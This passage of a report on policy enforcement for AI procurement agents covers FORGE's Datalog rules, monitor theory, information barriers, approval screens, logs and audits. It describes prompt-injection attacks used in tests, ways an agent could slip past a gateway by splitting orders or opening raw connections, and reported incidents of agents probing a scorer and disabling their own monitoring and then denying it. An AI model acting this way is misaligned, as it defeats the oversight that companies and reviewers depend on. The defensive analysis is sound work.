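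Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. A company that adds a mild rule after every incident could therefore end up blocking ordinary orders that score low on every rule. Kaptein and colleagues write that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, but they also list this problem among their open questions and say that the tools for finding such interactions don't exist yet.

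The formula also assumes that the policies are independent. Suppose the two scores of 0.1 come from two departments' versions of the same rule about outside emails. An action would then violate both or neither, so the combined score should be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If nobody knows how the three policies are related, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

A more basic weakness is that nobody has calibrated the scores. A score of 0.2 should mean that one in five such actions is a violation, and checking this would require many runs in which people had marked the violations. The paper's reference implementation, from Kyvvu, a company where two of the paper's three authors work, uses the scores to measure severity instead. The paper reports no experiments. For now, rules that return only 0 or 1 seem the better choice, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to be like this.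 With these rules, the formula blocks any action that violates at least one of them.

They also propose an organisation-wide budget, under which the engine should maximise the value of completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violating tasks below a limit. However, they score each task by its last step. Under their own example policies, an agent that emailed contract data and then saved an internal note would finish with a score near zero. Using the highest score from any step would avoid this.

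### Counting split orders

Datalog, a language of facts and rules, can express a limit on a running total. Palumbo and colleagues use such a rule in FORGE, their system for enforcing policies on agents. It stops a coding agent from making further edits once it has changed more than 1,000 lines without a security scan. The same pattern works for orders:

```
Spent(v, t) :-
    Vendor(v),
    t = sum x : { UnapprovedOrder(id, v, x) }.

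Deny(a) :-
    NewOrder(a, v, x),
    Spent(v, t),
    t + x > 5000,
    not Approved(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The first rule adds up the orders to vendor `v` that went through without approval. The second denies a new order if it would push that total above EUR 5,000 and nobody has approved it. On Monday the total starts at zero and the order passes. Tuesday's order also passes and brings the total to EUR 3,800. Wednesday's order would bring it to EUR 5,700, so the engine denies the order until a budget holder approves it.

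The rule needs the order number `id` because Datalog stores facts as a set, in which identical facts count once. Without the number, Monday's and Tuesday's orders would be the same fact, the total would stay at EUR 1,900, and Wednesday's order would pass.

Finance has to decide which orders count toward the same total. With no time limit, every regular vendor would eventually reach EUR 5,000, and after that even a box of printer paper would need approval. FORGE's version of Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so anyone writing a rule for "the last 30 days" must handle the dates by hand. A total per vendor also misses an agent that splits its purchases among three vendors. A total per repair ticket would catch that, but it would miss purchases split across three tickets for the same broken monitors. If the limit exists to protect a department's budget, a total per department may fit that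 purpose best.

The record must also remain available after the task ends. FORGE keeps a separate history for each session, so if Monday's and Wednesday's orders belong to different sessions, the amounts must come from the purchasing system.

Even a good rule acts late. By Wednesday, when the budget holder is deciding whether to finish the purchase, it is two-thirds complete and the company has already committed to spending EUR 3,800. Kaptein and colleagues suggest simulating how the agent's path might continue and scoring that as well as the next step, but they don't know whether this can be made reliable. For purchases, the company could require the agent to submit its whole shopping list before the first order.

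Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan ways around the thresholds. They considered this assumption fragile but reasonable for the agents of early 2026. It has looked weaker since July, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their automated scorer worked.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Theory from before language models sets a limit on all such systems. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions:

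- Each run either complies or doesn't, regardless of what happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The limit on unapproved spending meets all three. An approval on Friday doesn't undo an unapproved order on Wednesday. "Every supplier eventually gets a reply" isn't a safety property, because however long a supplier has waited, the reply may still come. "Every supplier gets a reply within five days" is one, but a monitor that can only block actions can't enforce it, since blocking an agent doesn't send an email. Schneider notes that some safety properties are unenforceable in this way. A monitor that can also insert its own actions could enforce the five-day rule, for instance by sending a standard reply on the fifth day.

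Schneider's first example, a rule against sending any message after reading a file, fits the contract leak almost exactly. The monitor needs only two states to enforce it. It starts in "nothing read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then refuses every send. Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's theory, also give history-based access rules as an example of what monitors can enforce. Schneider's rule would prevent the procurement agent's leak, but once the agent had looked up a contract, it could not email any supplier for the rest of the task.

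The company wants to keep all information in the contract from reaching a supplier, but Schneider's result means that a monitor can't enforce exactly that. Whether an offer of EUR 410 reveals anything depends on what the agent would have offered if the contract had contained a different price. If it would have offered EUR 410 anyway, the supplier has learned nothing. The monitor observes only one run, so it can't make this comparison and can only enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless emails. A rule that blocked every action would prevent all leaks, so evaluations of these systems also need to measure how much useful work the agent can still do.

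The same limit applies to fair supplier ranking. To tell whether the agent favours a supplier, someone has to compare how it ranked that supplier's offer with how it would have ranked the same offer under another name.

### How FORGE follows influence

FORGE records an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results as nodes in an event graph. An arrow from one event to another means the earlier event may have influenced the later one. Suppose Marta asks the agent to get a better price for monitors. The agent reads a confidential contract and a supplier's quote, then tries to email the supplier. A language model receives the whole conversation each time it writes a message, so FORGE draws an arrow from every earlier message to the new one. Arrows therefore lead from both the contract and the quote to the email, whether or not the model used them.

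This version of the main example by Palumbo and colleagues would cover the procurement agent:

```
Untrusted(e) :- OutsideText(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).

Secret(e) :- ConfidentialFile(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).

Deny(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

An event is untrusted if it is text from outside the company, or if it depends on an untrusted event. The second rule is recursive, so the label spreads along a chain of events of any length. The label for secret data spreads the same way. The last rule denies any email to someone outside the company that carries both labels.

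Before each action, FORGE gathers facts about the action, the actor's verified identity and the relevant part of the graph, then evaluates the rules. A single "deny" overrides any "allow", and if there is neither, FORGE applies the default the company has chosen. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try something else.

The rule is looser than Schneider's two-state monitor because it blocks an email only when the conversation carries both labels. If the agent has read only the contract and carelessly pastes a price from it into an email, the rule lets the email through. For an agent that reads suppliers' quotes all day, the rule blocks almost as many emails as the monitor would, since nearly every conversation soon carries both labels.

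The graph can also enforce the order of events. In a demonstration with Microsoft's VS Code Copilot Chat, FORGE let a coding agent publish its work only if a security scan had passed since the last edit. The company could use the same pattern to require an approval after the last price change. The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for another test is less strict. It accepts any confirmation the customer gave earlier in the conversation, even one for a different booking.

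#### Two conditions for the guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided there is complete mediation and faithful observation. Faithful observation means that the facts given to the engine correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the people and agents involved. The guarantee follows almost by definition from these two conditions, so its value to a company depends on whether the company can meet them.

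FORGE attaches its checks to the agent framework and to common software libraries for web requests. A program can bypass these checks by opening a raw network connection, unless a firewall blocks all other routes out. It is harder to ensure that FORGE observes the agent's actions and data accurately. If a tool starts several tasks at once, one of them may send a message before the graph has recorded the others. And if nobody marked the contract as confidential, the rule for secret data will not apply to it.

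### How FORGE performed

The smallest test used a GPT-4.1-mini agent and a document with a hidden instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address, supposedly for a compulsory audit. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it never sent them and still completed a harmless email task every time. Scenarios took an average of 5.3 seconds without FORGE and 7.6 to 11.1 seconds with it. The model was small even for its time, and a stronger one might have ignored the hidden instruction without FORGE.

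Another test involved MALADE, a system of five GPT-4.1 agents that assesses the effects of drugs. An agent needed approval before each session of queries to the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. All the answers were correct in both sets of trials. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 seconds without it. This tested procedure more than oversight, because the agent got its approval from a tool, and the refusal message included an instruction to keep calling that tool until it gave approval.

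The rules in the customer-service tests are closer to those of a purchasing department. Palumbo and colleagues used τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles bookings or orders for a simulated customer under a long written policy. They translated the airline's and the retailer's policies into several dozen Datalog rules each. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times with FORGE and four times without, for 1,968 trials in each condition. The agents had the written policy in both conditions.

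| | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average task success | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Blocking actions helped agents finish their tasks because breaking a rule often meant getting the wrong result, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. When FORGE refused a call and gave the reason, the agent often went on to do the right thing. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and 52 of those 68 still succeeded. Almost all of the airline gain came from the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something. The success rate on those rose from 38.6 to 69.7 per cent, while on the rest it stayed at 84.8 per cent.

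Task success is a poor measure of compliance, though. The benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database, so an agent can break a rule along the way and still get full marks. Without FORGE, agents in 17 retail trials looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials got full marks.

With 32 agents running at once, FORGE took a median of 0.72 milliseconds to make a decision, measured from the agent's side. Most of the extra time in the other tests came from agents retrying after a refusal.

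### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. FIDES, a 2025 design for agents, uses one label for whether data is trustworthy and another for whether it is confidential. Palumbo and colleagues describe its policy as two rules. The first bars an agent from taking a consequential action while its conversation contains untrusted text, so a procurement agent that has read even one supplier's quote can no longer place an order. The second bars an agent from sending confidential data to a recipient without clearance.

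Palumbo and colleagues wrote a more permissive policy that examines where each part of an action came from. It imposes three main requirements on an action that follows untrusted text:

- The recipient must come from the user's request, the company's own records or another trusted source.
- The user must have asked for this kind of action, such as a deletion or a payment. Only the original request counts as evidence.
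- The specific target must be one that the user named, or one that fits a description the user gave.

To enforce the last requirement when a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy itself finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. With this check alone, the agent could delete the right file, read the listing again, and delete the new largest file as well. An additional rule therefore blocks the deletion if any listing in the conversation shows a different file as the largest.

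They compared the two policies on AgentDojo, the benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool results. The agent used GPT-4o and went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs five times. In all the results below, the system also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed despite an attack | Successful attacks |
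|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model's list of permitted tools for the task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the permissive policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The permissive policy cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but it stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. The FIDES policy was about as secure but blocked far more of those tasks. A simple list of tools cut successful attacks to 3.1 per cent and left the agent more useful than either policy did. The list might be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but if an agent can spend money, the permissive policy's lower attack rate may justify losing another eleven percentage points of completed tasks.

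The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because it tested only the FIDES policy. The full design includes a planner that can hide tool results from the model until the model needs them, which may keep untrusted text out of a conversation for longer. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so agents built on current models may do better in every row of the table.

After FORGE blocked a call, the agents rarely found another way to complete the task. Under the permissive policy, they completed 36 of the 151 ordinary runs in which FORGE had blocked something. In the airline tests, a blocked call was usually a mistake that the refusal helped the agent correct, whereas in AgentDojo's ordinary tasks it was often something the user wanted.

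FORGE had blocked most of the attacks that were counted as successful. Excluding those lowers the permissive policy's success rate to 0.2 per cent, or 10 runs out of 4,745. All 10 came from a single attack in which the agent's final answer recommended the attacker's hotel. Making a recommendation takes no tool call, so FORGE had nothing to intercept. A procurement agent could fail in the same way by telling Marta that the attacker's company is the best supplier, and Marta might then place the order herself.

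Another failure occurred only when the system didn't repeat the user's request. In three runs, the attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates but with a maximum price, and the policy had no rule about prices.

### Information barriers

A company may also want to keep some of its own agents from knowing certain things. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalised a rule from the financial industry, now better known as an information barrier. A market analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans may not see those of its competitor. The rule sorts files by company and puts competing companies into the same class. A person may open a file f if the following holds for every confidential file g that the person has already opened:

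company(f) = company(g) or class(f) ≠ class(g)

A new analyst can open any file. After reading Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open a bank's files but not Oil Company B's. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because what the analyst may read depends on what the analyst has already read. The system must therefore record which files each analyst has opened.

Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the procurement agent from comparing competing suppliers' confidential prices, which is part of its job. Brewer and Nash exempt data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes, but a buyer eventually needs the names. A more workable arrangement would let one agent compare all the prices but give it no way to contact outsiders, and have other agents negotiate with one supplier each. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as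 there are companies in its largest class. By the same reasoning, four competing monitor suppliers would require four negotiating agents.

Information can also cross a barrier through a shared file. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone to write to one company's file while able to read another company's undisguised data. The rule is strict, since an analyst with access to two companies' data can write to neither company's files. For agents, a shared notes file or a common memory would be equivalent to the bank's file.

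Brewer and Nash insist that the record be kept for each person rather than each program, because otherwise an analyst could open one company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. Agents complicate this a little because a new agent with an empty memory has none of the information the last one read, whereas an analyst who switches programs still remembers it. But if Marta runs both agents and reads their reports, she has the information from both. The record should therefore cover Marta and everything that shares a memory with her agents.

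### When nobody is sure of the label

The rules so far treat a file as either confidential or not, but a classifier often makes that judgement and returns a probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system loses information if it turns each probability into a yes or no too early. In the paper's example, a classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing a company's secrets and another 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, both count as harmless, and an agent may send a text based on both to an outside service.

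The probability that at least one of the messages contains a secret is higher. If the two judgements are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. It could be as high as 0.70 if the classifier never errs on both messages, or as low as 0.45 if the second message contains a secret only when the first one does. The exact value depends on how the classifier's errors are related, which is usually unknown.

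Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case. Suppose an agent redacts a file, combines it with a second file and sends the result outside. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these are independent, the risk of a leak is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

In the worst case, the redaction fails only on sensitive files, and never when the second file is sensitive too. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks files at a risk of 30 per cent or above would stop the file under this calculation but send it under the other.

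That difference is small, but others are large. If a redaction tool with a failure rate of 0.1 misses a certain kind of price, running it twice leaves the rate at 0.1 because it misses the same prices both times. Treating the two runs as independent would wrongly give a rate of 0.01.

The failure rates have to come from tests on known examples. Under the statistical method that Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend, a redaction tool with no failures in 100 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tool fail more often, which is doubtful for a classifier that reads suppliers' emails.

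Calculating the worst case exactly becomes too slow as the number of facts grows, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts, and they prove that it never underestimates the worst case.

They tested it on recorded command-line and tool-using runs that were small enough to calculate the risk exactly. With a limit of 0.5, the approximation caught every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit and blocked no others. On the command-line runs, yes-or-no labels caught 70.2 per cent of those above the limit, and a simulation that assumed independence caught 83.0 per cent when it used the highest plausible value for each probability. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, which is slow compared with FORGE but a negligible delay for a purchase.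 However, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier's probabilities at random, so these results show that the approximation is accurate but don't show whether it stops real leaks.

The worst-case estimate becomes useless on long paths. If an agent combines twenty files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the monitor would block the result whatever the threshold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge this and see no way round it without better information about how the errors are related. The company could get some of that information by having a person label the few hundred contracts that matter most, leaving the classifier to judge only the rest.

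### When one agent hands work to another

Delegation can break an information barrier even if each agent keeps to its own permissions. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with one agent for advising clients and another for trading. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer may contain related market information, which would leave the advisory agent holding both that information and the details of the deal. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so a monitor has to track both agents' actions to detect the problem.

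For this to work, the second agent's answer must come with some facts about its path. Kaptein and colleagues want these to include at least the highest sensitivity level and any barriers the agent encountered. They leave open whether its violations should also count against the agent that delegated the task.

FORGE's graph can run through several agents, so the labels travel with the messages. If the procurement agent asks a quote-reading agent for a price, the answer is untrusted even if it is a single number, because an attacker may have chosen that number. The company needs a way to clear such labels, or the whole system soon becomes untrusted. For example, it could trust a price once a program has matched it with the supplier's published catalogue.

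Approvals, by contrast, shouldn't automatically carry over from one session to the next. In the MALADE test, each new session needed its own approval, even if the same kind of agent had received one a minute earlier.

Palumbo and colleagues applied a rule to an agent's answer in a demonstration with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people. They split the assistant into four agents with separate memories. When a manager's agent asked whether Alex was free that week, the agent with his private messages drafted a reply that mentioned his doctor's appointments. A rule against giving reasons rejected the draft. The agent had to rewrite it without access to the messages, and the new version gave only the times. The rule relied on a language model to recognise a reason, so a cleverly worded reply could have passed, and Palumbo and colleagues haven't measured how often that happens.

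### When the shared record is out of date

Two of the company's agents each order goods for EUR 2,600 from the same vendor at the same moment. Each check reads a running total of zero, so both orders pass and the company spends EUR 5,200. The rule is correct, but each check uses a record that doesn't yet include the other order.

Kyvvu's engine has this weakness. Its copies of the shared state match only after a short delay, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. They consider the delay harmless for most policies but say that the most sensitive barriers may need a stricter method. FORGE waits until its graph contains everything that influenced an action, but that doesn't help here because neither order influenced the other.

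The usual remedy in accounting software is to reserve the money first. Before the gateway forwards an order, it adds the amount to the running total in a single database operation, which fails if the new total exceeds EUR 5,000 and nobody has approved the order. The second agent then has to wait for approval. If the purchasing system rejects an order, the gateway releases the reservation. If the connection breaks and nobody knows whether the order went through, the reservation should stay until someone has checked, although this will occasionally hold up a legitimate purchase.

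### Steps outside the company

The record covers only the systems that the company controls. Kaptein and colleagues point out that if an outside service runs the agent and provides only logs, the company can detect violations but not prevent them. They leave agents that work across several organisations to future research, because it is unclear how far companies would trust each other's records or who would be liable for a mistake.

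Once the procurement agent tells a supplier's sales agent a price, the company can't find out where the price goes next. The safest assumption is that the supplier's whole organisation knows anything the procurement agent sends, and that anything the sales agent sends back is untrusted.

People can also break the chain, because FORGE cannot observe where a user's message came from. By convention, it links the message to the last message the user saw in that conversation. If Marta copies a supplier's email into a new conversation, the bank details in it appear to come from her. The policy that did best against FIDES in the AgentDojo tests trusts recipients named in the user's request, so it would accept an attacker's account number. The company could reduce this risk by giving employees a separate field for pasted text and labelling everything in it as untrusted.

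## Human approval, logs and audits

Many of the checks described so far can end in "escalate", which means a person has to decide, for example when an order is above EUR 5,000 or a score for the agent's path has passed a threshold. Kaptein and colleagues regard human approval as a step that a policy can call for, not as governance in itself. The policy still has to determine which actions need approval, what the approver sees and what the approval allows.

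### Approving one order

Marta's ten monitors cost EUR 5,203 with tax, so the gateway holds the order. It is simpler to pause the whole task than to let the agent carry on, because the agent might then tell staff when to expect monitors that nobody has approved. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes how the toolkit stops the run, gives the pending call to the application and later resumes from the saved state. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes a gate that can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

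An order should not wait that long, because prices and budgets change. A sample rule from Microsoft requires two approvers and times out after 30 minutes. For monitors, two working days would be more realistic, and an order that nobody has approved by then should lapse.

A prompt that reads "Submit order to V-1042?" gives the budget holder almost nothing to judge. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose four principles for the approval screen. For the monitors, they would lead to something like this:

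- **The user's own words.** Marta asked the agent to "replace the ten broken monitors".
- **The exact action.** The screen shows the supplier, item, quantity, total and delivery address, taken from the gateway's record and not from the agent's summary.
- **The combined effect.** One sentence connects the order with earlier steps, for instance "This brings spending with V-1042 to EUR 7,003 this month".
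- **Evidence for each claim.** Links lead to the quotes and the repair ticket, and the screen marks anything missing.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that prompts could show whether the user can undo the action. The budget holder would probably want to know that the supplier accepts cancellations until it ships the monitors.

The approval must then apply to this order and no other. The Cedar policy shown earlier compares only amounts, so it relies on the gateway to attach the right approval. If the gateway matched approvals by supplier alone, the approval for the monitors could cover EUR 5,203 worth of something else. A safer method uses a digest, a short string that a program calculates from data and that changes if any of the data changes:

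d = H(order number, supplier, bank account, item, quantity, total, address)

The budget holder's signed approval contains the digest d and an expiry time. Before forwarding the order, the gateway recalculates the digest and refuses the order if the result differs from d. It also marks the approval as used, so that a repeated request cannot place the order twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which each approval likewise permits only one execution. The approval becomes invalid if the target, value or starting state changes, and resubmitting it does not renew it.

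Payment law has required something similar for years. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, British rules that originated in EU law, the code that confirms a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee. Changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees. A company could approve an agent's shopping list in the same way. If finance wants to allow small price changes, the budget holder can approve a ceiling of EUR 5,300, and the digest then contains the ceiling instead of the total.

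### Estimating the load

A company can estimate the daily work of its reviewers before it switches on a gate:

hours = agents × actions per agent × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose the company runs 20 agents, each agent sends 50 actions a day through the gateway, and the gateway escalates 5 per cent of them. At five minutes each, the 50 reviews take a little over four hours a day. If a few added cautious rules raise the share to 20 per cent, the reviews take almost 17 hours a day, more than two people's full-time work.

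Five minutes is an assumption. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the display. At that pace, the 50 reviews would take about half an hour or less. But the participants had everything they needed on one screen, while a budget holder may have to look up a contract or call Marta.

The usual way to reduce reviewers' workload is to decide easy cases automatically. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first blocking prohibited actions, then allowing permitted low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. Like the cyber agencies' guidance, it sorts actions by reversibility and impact.

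### How often reviewers catch a bad action

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them malicious and some concerning procurement. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
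| Also the user's restrictions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of these two displays.

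If one of the company's 50 escalations each day were bad, reviewers with the error rates for the best display would approve a bad action about every four days and refuse about seven legitimate ones every day. Real rates would differ, because people who see mostly harmless requests get used to approving them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, as many as the company's reviewers would handle in a day.

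An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a budget holder accountable for the spending may well be more careful. Still, the results are a strong reason to put fixed rules and automated checks before the human reviewer.

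Smaller studies had similar findings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long displays of an agent's steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. Some involved both.

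Letting people write their own permission rules does not necessarily protect them better against an agent that oversteps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which actions an agent could take alone and which needed their approval. The agents carried out 148 actions that went too far, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

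Reviewers seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety, but a budget holder might likewise read one list of purchases more carefully than ten separate orders.

An "always approve" button, which OpenAI's *Human in the loop* supports, is a common remedy for approval fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices silently widen what the agent can do. The gateway should not offer this button for the EUR 5,000 rule, because one click would disable the rule for the budget holder's department.

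### What the log must contain

Months later, an auditor who has never met Marta may ask why the company bought the monitors. The log has to contain enough information for the auditor to repeat the decision, though the law's general logging duties don't clearly require that much.

| Field | Entry for the monitors |
|---|---|
| Agent | The procurement agent, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools |
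| Delegating person and task | Marta, repair ticket 3317 |
| Arguments | Supplier V-1042, ten monitors at EUR 430 |
| Facts used | Vendor approved, tax rate 21 per cent, no approval found, each with its source and time |
| Rule | The approval rule, with a digest of the policy in force |
| Verdict | Escalate |
| Approver | The budget holder, the time, the digest of the order and what the screen showed |
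| Result | The purchasing system's order number |

The auditor can use these entries to calculate 10 × 430 × 1.21 = 5,203 and confirm that the gateway correctly held the order. If the tax rate were missing, the auditor could not tell whether the rule applied.

AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, records the matching rule, the issuers of any credentials and a digest of the policy. It logs attribute names but not their values. An auditor could therefore learn that the engine had checked an order's total, but not that the total was EUR 5,203. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that fully reproducing a decision would require logging the request as well.

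#### Who can write to it

The gateway should write the log entries, because an agent with write access could record an approval that never happened or, after a prompt injection, delete the evidence of what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding every request to delete a log until a person approves it.

The credentials an agent uses for its work should also give it no power over its own oversight, including the settings that control monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

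AgenticRei's log is append-only, which means that its software accepts new entries but no changes. An administrator who can edit the underlying files could still alter it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by including the previous digest in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters Tuesday's entry, none of the later digests match. The administrator could recalculate them all to hide the change, so the company should send the latest digest to an outsider, such as its auditor, every day. This method cannot detect orders that were never logged.

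#### The log as a privacy problem

A log this detailed brings together information that the company otherwise keeps apart. An employee without access to the contract archive might find suppliers' confidential prices in the log. An agent that searches the log to answer questions could disclose those prices across an information barrier. The log also records how long each budget holder spends on each approval, and a manager could use those times to rank budget holders.

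The company can keep sensitive values in a separate encrypted store and put only their digests in the log. A plain digest of a price is easy to reverse, because a computer can quickly try all ten million possible amounts in whole cents up to EUR 100,000. Adding a long random number to each value before calculating the digest prevents this. When the company no longer needs a value, it deletes the value and the random number, and the chain of digests stays intact. After that, nobody can reconstruct the decision, so the company should keep the values at least until the auditors have finished.

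### How auditors test the approval rule

Auditors examine a control's design separately from its operation. To test the design, an auditor follows one order from Marta's request to the supplier and asks whether the control would satisfy the requirement if everything worked as described. The auditor should ask about commitments made by email at this stage.

To test the operation, the auditor takes a sample of orders above EUR 5,000 and looks for an approval that matches each order and predates it. The sample should come from the purchasing system or suppliers' invoices, not the gateway's log, because the log omits orders that bypassed the gateway.

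Small samples miss rare failures. If a share p of large orders lacks approval, the probability that a random sample of n orders contains none of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent and the auditor samples 25 orders, the probability of finding no exceptions is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent. If the auditor sampled 60 orders and found no exceptions, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. To conclude that it is below 2 per cent, they would need about 150 orders without an exception.

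With continuous monitoring, a program checks every order against the approvals each night, so there is no sampling error. For a rule like this one, it costs little and finds an unapproved order the next day instead of the next year. However, it can only confirm that an approval exists. To find out whether budget holders read what they approve, the company could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a test order that they should refuse, after making sure it cannot reach a supplier.

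The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to prioritize cases in which a guardrail was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. These cases show what the agent has been attempting, but the auditor also needs a random sample to find bad orders that everyone approved.

#### When the agent changes between audits

Audit results for the gateway usually remain valid as long as nobody changes its code or policy, but the agent is less stable. Mushahwar and Wagner (2026), in *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, warn that a vendor's model update can instantly change the behaviour of every application that uses the model, without notice to the companies concerned. They advise companies to track model versions and test for changes after each update.

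A new model affects some controls more than others. The gateway's comparison of a total with EUR 5,000 does not involve the model, so the March test still holds. Supplier ranking depends heavily on the model, so an audit of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. The coverage of the approval rule depends partly on the model, because a new one may be more likely to order through a supplier's website or split a purchase. After each update, the company should repeat its tests for ways around the gateway and check whether the number of orders just under EUR 5,000 has risen.

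A new prompt or tool can have the same effect, which is why the log entry above includes their versions. The auditor can then divide the sample by version, but 60 orders spread evenly over four versions of the model leave only 15 for each. Fifteen orders without an exception show only that the failure rate for that version is below about 18 per cent. For controls that depend on the model, running a fixed set of test tasks before each new version goes live would give better evidence sooner.

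### Trying out a rule before it blocks

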